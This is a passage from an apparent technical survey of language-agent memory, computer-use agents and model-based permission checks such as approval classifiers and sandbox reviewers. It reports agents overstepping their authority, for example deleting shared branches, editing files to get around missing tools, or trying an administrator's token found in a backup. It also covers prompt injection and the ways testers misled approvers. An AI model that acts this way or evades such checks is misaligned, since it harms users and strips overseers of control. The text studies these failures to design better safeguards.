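The published scores don't isolate the effect of compaction. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the new model completed 58.1% and its predecessor 52.8%, but OpenAI ran the new model at a higher reasoning effort and left compaction on in every test. Measuring how much the training contributed would require a run with compaction off. The claim about 24-hour tasks has no success rate attached.

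OpenAI's current documentation, whose examples include GPT-6.2 Astra, describes the compacted item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable." The item carries forward earlier state and reasoning and, under automatic compaction, the definitions of tools that a developer added during the conversation. For a connected outside service, however, it saves only a label, so the developer has to supply the address and credentials again with the next request. Even when the model condenses its own working state, then, the authority to use the service stays outside that state.

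A sample response from OpenAI contains the user's original message in plain text beside the encrypted item, so a developer can read some of what survived compaction, but not what the model concluded from it. OpenAI also tells developers to pass on the output of its separate compaction service unchanged.

Vercel, which offers a gateway to several companies' models, notes that a developer can send the compacted item in place of the original history. A user in an OpenAI forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, warned that this ties developers to OpenAI if they discard the original conversation. Keeping the original as well avoids this, because another company's model can then read the history, although it will have to condense it itself.

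### Memory in the weights

The most concrete recent experiment on changing a model's weights during use tested skill, not memory of facts. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes the work, which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors published in November 2026 without peer review. They gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, graded answers to practice maths problems, and a Python workspace without training tools. In each session the model could test an edit by running itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it.

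Eight reported sessions led to three submitted edits and five withdrawals. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another raised it by 4.0 points, and the third by 0.5 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves.

Each session began from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate across sessions, as they would have to in a lasting memory. Remembering a fact about a user also differs from getting better at maths, because the model would have to recall one statement exactly without disturbing its other knowledge. Fan, Liu and their co-authors themselves want a person to approve every model that has modified itself.

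It would be hard for a reviewer to decide whether to approve an edit to a model's weights just by inspecting it. The Rio Times describes related work in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights, and the model's score on a maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. A tiny edit can evidently have a large effect, so the reviewer would learn little from its size and would have to test what the model does.

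Changed weights still have to be stored by someone. A service that changed the weights for each user would have to store a full copy of the model per user, which is 54 gigabytes for a 27-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight. LoRA adapters would take much less space, and the host could load, remove or restore a user's whole adapter, but not a single fact inside it.

### A false preference found in the tenth session

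Suppose a developer in a hurry tells an agent to skip the tests "this once". At the end of the session, the agent saves this as "the user likes to skip tests". In the tenth session, the developer discovers that an untested change has broken the build and wants to know why it wasn't tested.

With a host store, the developer can search the memory files for "tests" and find the sentence. If the host recorded which session it came from, the developer can check that session's log to see what they actually said. They can then replace the entry with "the user skipped tests once, during an urgent fix" or delete it. They should also check for other notes the agent may have based on the false one, such as a release procedure in session four that omits the tests. The current context window still contains the old sentence, so the developer should start a new session before testing the correction.

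Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026, in Hungarian) describes a case Anthropic published in which Claude played the game Pokémon Red. The player has to cross a mountain from west to east. Claude noted that a building near the western entrance was on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it concluded that it was past the mountain. In the run with the false note, Claude fell from the same ledge three times, went back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond.

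Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same folder of notes. Claude compared them with the word-for-word log of the session, found the mistake and corrected the entry. With the corrected note, it reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. This single example doesn't show how often dreaming finds errors, but it does show that the correction required a readable note and a separate record to check it against. The notes agreed with one another, so reviewing them alone would not have revealed the mistake.

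Suppose the agent has no memory file and instead continues one long conversation, which the provider compacts at the end of each session. By the tenth session, the history has been compacted nine times. If each compaction has a 95% chance of preserving the words "this once", the phrase has about a 63% chance of surviving all nine (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). Compaction alone could therefore turn an instruction that the agent understood correctly on the first day into the false preference.

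The developer could edit the sentence in a readable summary, but can't find it in an encrypted item. The quickest repair is to add a message saying that the agent must always run the tests, but the old preference may still be in the item, and a later compaction may keep it and drop the correction. If someone kept the original history, a more thorough repair is to go back to the text of the first session, remove or clarify the instruction, and compact the later sessions again in order. The developer may have to do this in stages, because OpenAI requires each input to fit in the model's window.

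If the agent had learned to prefer skipping tests through changes to its weights, the developer would have no sentence stating that preference to find. They could ask the model whether it skips tests, but its answer might not match its behaviour, so they would have to observe it on a range of coding tasks. Further training on examples in which the agent runs the tests might change its behaviour on similar tasks, but could also have side effects on others.

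The cleaner method is to restore the weights from before the first session, correct the record of that session and repeat all the later training. This requires a store outside the model that holds a copy of those weights and the logs of every session since. Removing only the first session's adapter wouldn't be enough if the agent kept training on its own work, because it skipped the tests in sessions two to nine and may have learned the habit again from those examples.

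None of these repairs undoes the untested changes the agent has already pushed. The developer needs a record of the agent's actions to find those changes.

Deleting the preference completely is harder than correcting it. A host store may have copies in the session log, older versions of the file and backups, but the host can search them. A provider can delete an encrypted item as a whole. If the model's weights were changed to store the preference, the only way to be sure it is gone is again to go back to a version that never learned it. Whether a company has to do this is partly a legal matter, which depends on who runs the host program.

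### What a designed store throws away

People who expect models to take over memory can reasonably object that a store designed by people keeps what its designers thought would matter, and the model may later need something else. In the example, a form with a box for "testing preference" but no room for the words "this once" would have produced the false record even if the model had made no mistake.

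Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), which includes the Pokémon case, supports this reply. According to A1.ro's Romanian account, *Anthropic dezvăluie că inteligența artificială Claude poate „visa”*, when Anthropic told models to record only their failures, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost a large part of the benefit they got from memory. The earlier, weaker Sonnet 4.6 lost less, as the absorption forecast would predict.

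IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* reports that memory substantially improved two models' scores on a series of database questions in which a model can learn from its earlier mistakes. Opus 5.5 improved from 0.655 without memory to 0.838 with it, and Sonnet 5.5 improved from 0.644 to 0.833.

Models have also become better at choosing what to write down. Over about 10,000 steps of Pokémon Red, the older Sonnet 3.7 filled 413 files with nearly a million characters and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. At one point it spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5 wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges. It left out anything it could read from the screen, such as its money, and kept strategies and rules that it had tested. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, points out that one game per model is not a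 statistical sample. Fable 5 may also play better, so its notes may not account for all of the difference in badges.

These arguments support letting the model select what to keep, but they give no reason to move the records into the model. In all these experiments, Claude's memory stayed in outside files and its weights didn't change. A model can also select badly. Claude itself wrote the false note about the building, and Sonnet 3.7 kept so many notes that they soon went out of date and it spent more and more time tidying them.

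If the host keeps the original text, as Anthropic's service does in its session log, the model can go back to it when its notes are wrong or incomplete. The Stainless experiment followed this pattern. Claude built a wiki from the documents over repeated sessions of dreaming, and its success on a 25-question test rose from 13% to 48% as the number of sessions grew from 2 to 128. Combining the wiki with a search tool raised an overall score from 54% to 61%. For another test, on company merger documents, Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) reports 87% accuracy with a wiki and 73% with direct document search on questions that required several sources.

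Keeping the originals has drawbacks. Portfolio notes that maintaining a memory takes considerable computing power. A full log also contains passwords that someone pasted by accident, remarks about colleagues and every preference the user has since withdrawn. Deleting the log protects the user but removes the evidence the agent could check its notes against. If a company erases session logs after thirty days, a false note that someone discovers in the third month will be much harder to trace.

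## What changes when a multimodal model sees and operates the screen itself

Early language models took in only text, so an agent using a website or a desktop needed other software to describe the screen to the model and to turn the model's answer into a click in the right place. Multimodal models, which also take in images, can now read the screen and choose where to click. This is one of the clearest cases in language agents of the model absorbing work that other software used to do, but it also makes the agent's actions harder for a host program to check.

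### Describing an image or showing it to the model

Sumers and colleagues compared two designs in 2023. In the modular design, a captioning model turns each image into text and a separate language model reasons over that text. In the integrated design, a single model converts the image directly into the same kind of internal representation it uses for words.

The integrated design avoids losing information in captions. Suppose the "Send" button on a payment form is greyed out because the payee field is empty. The caption "a payment form with a Send button" doesn't mention that the button is disabled, which the agent needs to know, and even a very capable language model can't recover that detail from the caption. A model that receives the image can look at the button again with the task in mind.

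The drawback is that an integrated model ties perception to reasoning, which Sumers and colleagues expected to make an agent more specialised and harder to update. With a separate captioner, a developer can read the captions to see whether the agent misread the screen or reasoned badly about it, and can replace the captioner alone. If an integrated model misreads a new style of icon, retraining it may also change how it plans, so the developer has to test both perception and planning again.

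### How models absorbed the page parser

In *UI-TARS*, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) made the early case for putting everything in one model. Many of the agents they reviewed received a web page as HTML or as an accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements that screen readers also use. These descriptions were long, differed between platforms, and often required system-level permissions to obtain.

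Later agents used screenshots but relied on separate components to locate items on the screen. Text-recognition software and object detectors found the buttons and drew marked boxes around them, so the model could refer to a mark instead of a position. Other systems had one model decide to click "the search box" and a second model find its coordinates. *OmegaUse* (2026) describes pipelines of this kind, including some that use a screen parser called OmniParser to give the planner a structured description.

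Qin and colleagues wanted to replace these pipelines with a "native" agent model that takes in only screenshots and returns mouse and keyboard actions. They objected to pipelines much as Lee objected to host code in general. Developers have to revise hand-written workflows whenever an interface changes, an error in one module can disrupt the rest, and the underlying model rarely learns from the agent's experience. The coupling that worried Sumers and colleagues was an advantage to them, because new training data would improve the whole agent at once.

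The developers of UI-TARS acknowledged that training data was hard to get. A separate locator can learn from screenshots with labelled buttons, but an end-to-end model needs examples that combine perception, reasoning and action over a whole task, and people had rarely recorded these. The developers trained existing vision-language models on about 50 billion more tokens and collected new attempts at tasks from hundreds of virtual machines. They also used parsing tools to extract the type, position and text of each element in a large set of screenshots. They therefore still relied on parsing, but to prepare training data instead of while the agent was running.

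UI-TARS completed 24.6% of the tasks on OSWorld, compared with 22.0% for Claude at the time. It scored 38.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can point to the right element in professional software. According to OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 92.7% on the same test without tools. Models now evidently do most of what the separate locator did.

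### High scores on short tasks, lower scores on long ones

In the original OSWorld study, the best agent completed fewer than 12.2% of 369 tasks and people completed 72.4%, as Zhu and Cai report. Several developers now report scores above the human level on a later version, OSWorld-Verified, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026). Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, from a single run, in a category that excludes accessibility trees and coding actions. An agent restricted this way is close to the native agent that Qin and colleagues had in mind. The overall leader, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, scored 90.2%, but comparing the two scores doesn't show what caused the difference.

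A typical task on the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the XLANG Lab and collaborators, introduced 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim through an old web portal. It collects receipts from email, matches them to bank charges, finds an employee's details in an earlier report, and may have to change the claim when a new email arrives.

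The benchmark gives each task a score s between 0 and 1, based on an average of about 27 checkpoints. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study that uses the benchmark, defines the two summary scores for N tasks as

Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

The two can differ widely. The table combines the original June results with later ones from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI (a project partner), OpenAI's announcement, and the benchmark tracker Steel.dev.

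| Model | Conditions | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Original June run, all 108 tasks | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Higher of two leaderboard entries at maximum effort | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lower of the two entries | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's run, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's run on the 82 tasks that work offline | Not given | 72.6% |

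These figures suggest rapid progress since June, but they don't support a ranking. Steel.dev warns that the releases, tasks and graders differ, and the two entries for Opus 5 are 13 points apart on full completion. A partial score can also be high when many tasks are unfinished. In the higher Opus 5 entry, the agent fully completed 44.3% of tasks and had a partial score of 77.7%, so the unfinished tasks must have averaged about 60%, since (77.7 − 44.3) / (100 − 44.3) ≈ 0.60. An employer may still reject an expense claim with 60% of the work done.

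*OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures in the June runs to the agent losing track of the task rather than to trouble with clicking. Agents dropped constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, and submitted work without checking it. A host program might help with some of these problems by keeping a record of the task's state, as the ledger did for the small models on DeepPlanning.

Moving screens were an exception, because an agent that works from occasional screenshots can understand a screen correctly and still act after it has changed. In one hotel-booking task, a pop-up drifted across the page. The agent correctly located the close button in its screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the click arrived. People find it easy to close a moving pop-up. Of the tasks that would take a skilled person under 30 minutes, only 11.1% were also easy for the agents, and 44.4%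 were hard.

### The click still passes through the host

As with other tool calls, the model only returns a request, here the word "click" and a pair of coordinates. In the *OSWorld 2.0* experiments, Claude models made these requests through Anthropic's computer-use tool, and the other models wrote commands for pyautogui, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard. The host program carried out each action, paused for three seconds, and supplied the next screenshot.

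The model has taken over reading the screen and choosing where to click. The host can still refuse actions, but it may no longer have enough information to identify which ones it should refuse.

### Checking a payment and checking a click

Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices of up to $500 to approved suppliers. If the agent uses a typed interface, one that names the operation and the kind of value each field must contain, its request might be

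send_payment(amount = 400, payee = "Acme Ltd")

The host can check this without interpreting an image. It only has to confirm that the amount is at most 500 and that the payee is on the list. Zhu and Cai add that the receiving service can identify the caller, check the fields and keep a record of the request.

If the agent instead uses the bank's website, its last request might be

click(812, 544)

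A click at a set of screen coordinates contains neither the amount of a payment nor the payee. The same coordinates could be "Send" in one window and "Cancel" in another. The agent may have typed the amount several steps earlier, and the payee may have scrolled off the screen. Zhu and Cai list other things that affect what a click means, including timing, notifications and hidden state in the application. A host can easily block or allow every click, but to allow only payments under $500, it has to interpret the screen.

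The model may not need the old page parser's accessibility tree to find the button, but the host could use it to look up what is at the coordinates before it clicks. This would catch some mistakes, but the element might be labelled only "Continue", and a malicious website can choose a misleading label. The page can also change between the check and the click, as it did with the drifting pop-up.

The host could have the model describe each click before making it, but the description may not match the coordinates. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites AppAgent, a smartphone agent, as an example of how an agent can identify the right element and still narrowly miss it. Even Astra, which scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, misses about seven times in every hundred attempts, though the test is meant to be difficult. If the model's description is "Save draft" but its coordinates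 fall on "Send", a host that approves the click based on the description will send the payment.

Better models make fewer harmful choices. On OpenAI's internal test of computer-use safety, which uses tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour, Astra failed 2.4% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A second model could also interpret the screen and approve or reject each click, but the check would depend on that model's judgement.

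Checking clicks alone would also leave a large gap, because computer-use agents often do much of their work outside the visible interface. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its activity to code, files and direct calls to services. Across GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents bypassed the user-facing interface in about a third of tasks. In one purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. A protection enforced only by the spreadsheet program doesn't stop an agent that edits the file directly. Complete mediation requires the host to check these direct operations as well as actions in the interface.

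Typed requests have limits too. A payment of $400 to Acme can satisfy both rules even if the company owes Acme nothing. Zhu and Cai also point out that a series of permitted calls can have a forbidden result. Ten payments of $400 would each be under the $500 limit, so the host would need another rule for the daily total.

### Typed interfaces, restricted accounts and confirmation

Zhu and Cai recommend that agents use typed calls where these are adequate, operate the screen only where necessary, and follow the same policy in both cases. Otherwise, they warn, the screen becomes "a path around controls rather than a compatibility mechanism." For example, if the host rejects a typed payment of $900, the agent might make the payment on the bank's website instead. It could do this without bad intent, since agents in *OSWorld 2.0* often looked for another route when they met an obstacle.

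Agents can already combine typed tools with the graphical interface. OSWorld-MCP (2025) is a benchmark that offers both. But a lot of software has no suitable typed interface, which is one of the main reasons to let an agent operate a screen.

A restricted account avoids the need to interpret clicks. The company could give the agent its own bank login that can prepare payments but not release them, so the bank will refuse to release the money wherever the agent clicks. This works only if the bank offers such an account and the agent can't use anyone else's. An agent working in a browser where the finance director is already signed in has all of the director's permissions.

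Restricting the account doesn't prevent misuse of the permissions that remain. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent pushed a project to a shared repository as instructed, but the project included a settings file with a secret key. An account limited to pushing code to that repository would still have allowed this. To stop the leak, the repository service would have had to scan the files for secrets before accepting them.

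The receiving service is often the best place for a check, because it gets the details that the click leaves out. When the agent presses "Send", the browser submits the amount and the payee to the bank, which can apply the same rules the host would have applied to a typed request. For a large payment, the bank can also hold it and ask a person to confirm.

That confirmation has to reach the person somewhere the agent can't act. If it appears on the desktop the agent is operating, the agent can click "Confirm" itself. A message to the finance director's phone would work if the agent has no access to the phone. The message should show the amount and payee that the bank received, not the agent's account of them. Someone has to be available to answer, so a company would probably require confirmation only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as large payments and deletions.

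### Robots and the same division of work

Robot designers face a similar choice. The robotic counterpart of the native computer-use agent is the vision-language-action model, which takes an instruction and a camera image and directly outputs the robot's movements. It combines perception, planning and motor control in one model.

Zhou and colleagues argue that this design struggled on long tasks. The model could not plan far enough ahead, and when an intermediate step failed, people had difficulty diagnosing the failure or recovering from it. One model also has to meet conflicting demands, because planning can take time while controlling an arm requires fast, continuous responses.

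In a newer design, a language or multimodal model plans the task and calls vision-language-action models for single skills, such as grasping, pouring or inserting. Each skill returns either a success signal or a description of what went wrong, which the planner can use to revise the plan. SayCan, with its 551 ready-made skills, was an early version of this design.

The planner is still a model rather than host code, but separating planning from movement lets the host check the planner's requests. For example, a rule can allow or reject a request to "pour from the kettle into the cup". With a single end-to-end model, the host receives only a stream of movements, which are as hard to judge by rule as clicks.

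Zhou and colleagues argue from architecture and do not measure the two designs against each other. Some experimental evidence supports a third approach, in which a model predicts the results of possible movements and the robot uses those predictions to plan. Zhu and Cai describe V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from fewer than 62 hours of robot video. In two laboratories, it could plan robot arm movements towards a goal shown in an image. The tests did not cover long-term goals, varied hardware or open human environments, so they provide little evidence about which design would work best in a home.

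A typed request is also less of a safeguard for a robot than for a bank. Permission to pour from a kettle doesn't ensure that the arm will avoid someone's hand on the way to the cup, and restoring an earlier version can't undo a burn. Limits on speed, force and reach therefore have to apply to the movements themselves, whichever design produces them. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard, a common software layer through which agents could find and operate many kinds of device. Zhu and Cai note that its hardware limits, lists of permitted actions and human supervision depend on how each developer implements it.

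## Whether a model's own judgement can replace an outside permission check

A host program can't apply a $500 payment limit to an unlabelled click unless something interprets the screen, which a language model can do. A model can also judge other actions that are harmless in one situation and damaging in another. Some developers therefore let a model decide whether an agent may go ahead, where a person or a fixed rule used to decide.

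Language agents can use a model's judgement to control access in two ways. The agent's own model may refuse an instruction it judges improper. Alternatively, the host may send each proposed action to a second model and carry it out only if that model approves. Host code enforces the second model's decision, so the agent can't override it.

### Why people and fixed rules fall short

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the command `make clean && make`. In one project, this deletes only files that the compiler can regenerate, but in another, `clean` is defined to delete the source code and its history. A rule that checks only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

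Asking the user about every command works poorly too. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests they read plans more closely than individual commands.

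Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. Anthropic's model-based approver blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a specially built environment, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own data, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the testers and the approver.

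Users also switch the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests disabled. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with `python`, which permits almost anything a program can do. Without a model's judgement, then, many users would realistically have no check at all.

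### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In August 2026 Anthropic made its approver, auto mode, the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. Fixed rules allow many actions without a model's approval. The agent can read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project folder because the user can review those edits through version control. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one.

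The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it examines the same material again and reasons at length. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also lacks context, so if the agent cancels job "abc123", it can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

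When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user is asked to step in. But often no user is watching. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), scheduled runs on Anthropic's cloud normally start in auto mode, and any request that still needs a person waits until someone opens the session.

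Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Number of actions | Safe actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 0.4% | Not measured |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Not measured | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Not measured | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. In one incident, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and it deleted branches from the shared repository. The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

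The quick first check alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second check reduced the interruptions but let more dangerous actions through. A better model could improve both figures, but someone at Anthropic still had to choose how many missed dangerous actions to accept for each interruption avoided.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had authorised it. For example, it treated an instruction to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history. More information about what a command does would not correct this kind of mistake.

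Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public, the share of Apollo's synthetic attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending secrets outside the company. The category is fixed, but a model still has to recognise that an action belongs in it.

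### OpenAI's approver at the edge of the sandbox

In OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, a separate agent reviews only the actions that the Codex sandbox forbids. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

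The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases. Trębacz and colleagues also report that stronger models are better at detecting risk and working out what the user intended. This supports the forecast that models will take over more permission judgements.

Still, they don't expect such an approver to provide guarantees. Testers found ways to mislead it, and an agent that deliberately hid its aims could make a harmful request look ordinary or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, says the feature should "complement, not replace, good sandbox design". In OpenAI's example, the sandbox handled almost 93% of the actions, so most of the limits on the agent still didn't depend on the reviewer.

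### What researchers found when they tested approvers

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests where the agent could easily go too far. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel a stale job while similar jobs belonging to other people are running. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%).

Of these 115 actions, 51 were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without calling the classifier. For example, when the usual command for managing jobs was missing, the agent could edit the file that listed the jobs. A smarter classifier would not have prevented this part of the failure, which came from a fixed rule that treated project files as safe.

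The classifier allowed 64 (70.3%) of the other 91 unsafe actions, which it did examine, and blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it examined. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because their benchmark deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The tests also date from spring 2026, before Anthropic's later improvements. The results show that an approver's error rate can depend heavily on the requests it receives.

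Wu and colleagues tried to give the approver better evidence. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the working environment before deciding whether to allow it. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which network connections it attempted. A model compares these effects with the user's request. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

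On SABER, a benchmark of development tasks that can easily cause harm, 6.7% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six other systems. On tasks where the harmful behaviour was hidden in an ordinary-looking tool, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. Caper also blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks where the tool was harmless. Auto mode was one of the six systems, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its score doesn't represent Anthropic's product.

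Caper depends heavily on the host program, which, rather than the model, has to make the copy, record the effects and restore the earlier state. Caper also has to disable outside connections during the trial run, because restoring a folder can't undo the leak of a secret. So the model judged better because the host gave it better evidence and prevented lasting effects until the model had decided.

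### How well agents restrain themselves

Some recent models resist prompt injection well without an approver. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With permission checks off, attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models 0.09% of the time on average. With auto mode on, none succeeded against three Claude models. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review on.

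The Claude models' own resistance therefore accounted for nearly all of their protection in this test. But the attackers had developed their methods against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to the models being tested. Repeating each scenario ten times also provides less evidence than 720 separate scenarios would. Because resistance differed between companies' models, a host that lets users switch models cannot assume that a new model will resist attacks as well as the previous one.

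Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, studied whether models can judge the authority of the instructions they receive. In the study, an agent managed files, had a simulated tool for deleting them, and found a record in its memory that falsely claimed the authority to order a deletion.

In one experiment, Leong gave ten models this record with no instruction to examine it, then with one of two instructions to think about it first. The table shows how often six of the models requested the deletion, out of 150 trials for each condition.

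| Model | No instruction to reflect | Told to report its findings | Told to consider authenticity, then proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 150 | 6 | 150 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 150 | 135 | 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 150 | 10 | 58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thinking first helped most models, but the wording of the instruction could reverse the effect. GPT-4.1-mini almost never deleted the files under one instruction and always did under the other. The two instructions differed in length and content as well as in their endings, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences changed the result.

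Across the ten models, 3,000 responses followed an instruction to reflect, and 509 of them requested the deletion. In 25 of those 509, the model also expressed doubt about the record's authority. These 25 came from only two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-nano, and included just 12 distinct responses. A model that expressed doubt usually didn't delete the files.

The first version of the paper, in August 2026, suggested that GPT-4.1-mini nearly always detected the forgery and deleted the files anyway. But its scoring relied on keywords, so it counted even statements that there was no sign of a fabricated claim as detections. Leong corrected this in October, and the new results give little support to the idea that models commonly recognise a forged instruction and follow it anyway.

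They do show that models will act on instructions nobody has verified. When the record was a casual request from a colleague who gave a plausible reason and claimed no authority, all ten models requested the deletion in at least 71 of 150 trials. These included the two Claude models that had refused the forged order every time, so a model that refuses an official-sounding forgery may still comply with a casual request. No rule in that experiment prohibited the deletion, so complying wasn't necessarily wrong.

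An explicit prohibition helped considerably. When the system prompt gave 15 models read-only access and forbade deletion, 12 never requested a deletion in 500 trials each, but GPT-4.1-mini still requested one in 24.0% of its trials. In a separate test, an automated attacker that kept revising its wording found a reliable attack on GPT-4.1-mini within 50 attempts, but found none against Claude Sonnet 5 in 900.

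The measured violation rate can depend heavily on what counts as a violation. Leong tested 29 models on 50 differently worded false orders while a second record said to preserve a certain folder. On average, the models asked to delete that folder by name in 1.21% of trials. But they often asked to delete its parent folder instead, which would delete the protected folder too, and counting those requests raises the rate to 12.9%. Leong chose the broader count after seeing the data, but it is closer to what the folder's owner would care about.

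These are one researcher's results, and no one else has replicated them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a smaller study of four coding agents, also found that agents usually restrain themselves. With a neutral file of rules and no outside gate, the agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. With a gate, none got through, but one agent tried a forbidden operation seven times in a single step, using every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. It then openly reported what it had tried. The study's preset analysis reached no verdict on any of its formal questions, so the counts are only suggestive.

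### Where the outside check failed

Leong also built an outside check and tested it with three models in a sandbox with real files. Before memory records reached the model, the check rejected any that were unsigned, forged, altered or out of date. It allowed deletions only with a token, a digital permit that covered only certain folders.

In 1,350 trials, the agents tried 83 times to remove a file outside a token's scope, and every attempt failed. In 34 of those attempts, the path appeared to be inside the permitted folder but contained a link that led elsewhere. A simpler check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34. The check blocked these attempts because its designer had anticipated links, and other weaknesses may remain. Leong describes the trials as a test that the code works correctly, not an estimate of how well it would resist a determined attacker.

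The outside check failed when a harmful request stayed within the rules. In 42 trials, the agent received a properly signed record containing a request to delete files in a folder that the token covered. Nobody wanted the deletion, but the agent carried it out in 31 of the trials. The signature confirmed who had sent the record, and the token confirmed that the agent was allowed to delete files in that folder. Neither showed whether the user wanted the deletion, so the model had to judge that itself.

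Fixed rules have a similar gap when an agent shares information. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) point out that a rule that blocks unapproved services cannot stop an agent from telling an approved one too much. If an agent may use a restaurant-booking service, a rule that checks only the destination would let it send the guest's medical history along with the booking.

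One proposal is to describe each transfer of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the terms on which the sender passes it on. A program outside the agent could then block medical information from going to a restaurant without calling a model each time. However, someone first has to label the information. "Severe nut allergy" is medical, and the restaurant needs to know it. Blocking all medical information could therefore put the guest in danger, while allowing all of it would let the agent send the guest's full medical history.

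Tran and colleagues propose combining fixed rules with a component that interprets context, both outside the agent. The fixed rules would handle clear cases, and the interpreting component, which may use a model, would handle ambiguous ones. They report no tests of this design. It would reduce the number of decisions that depend on a model's judgement, but probably not to zero.

### Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data

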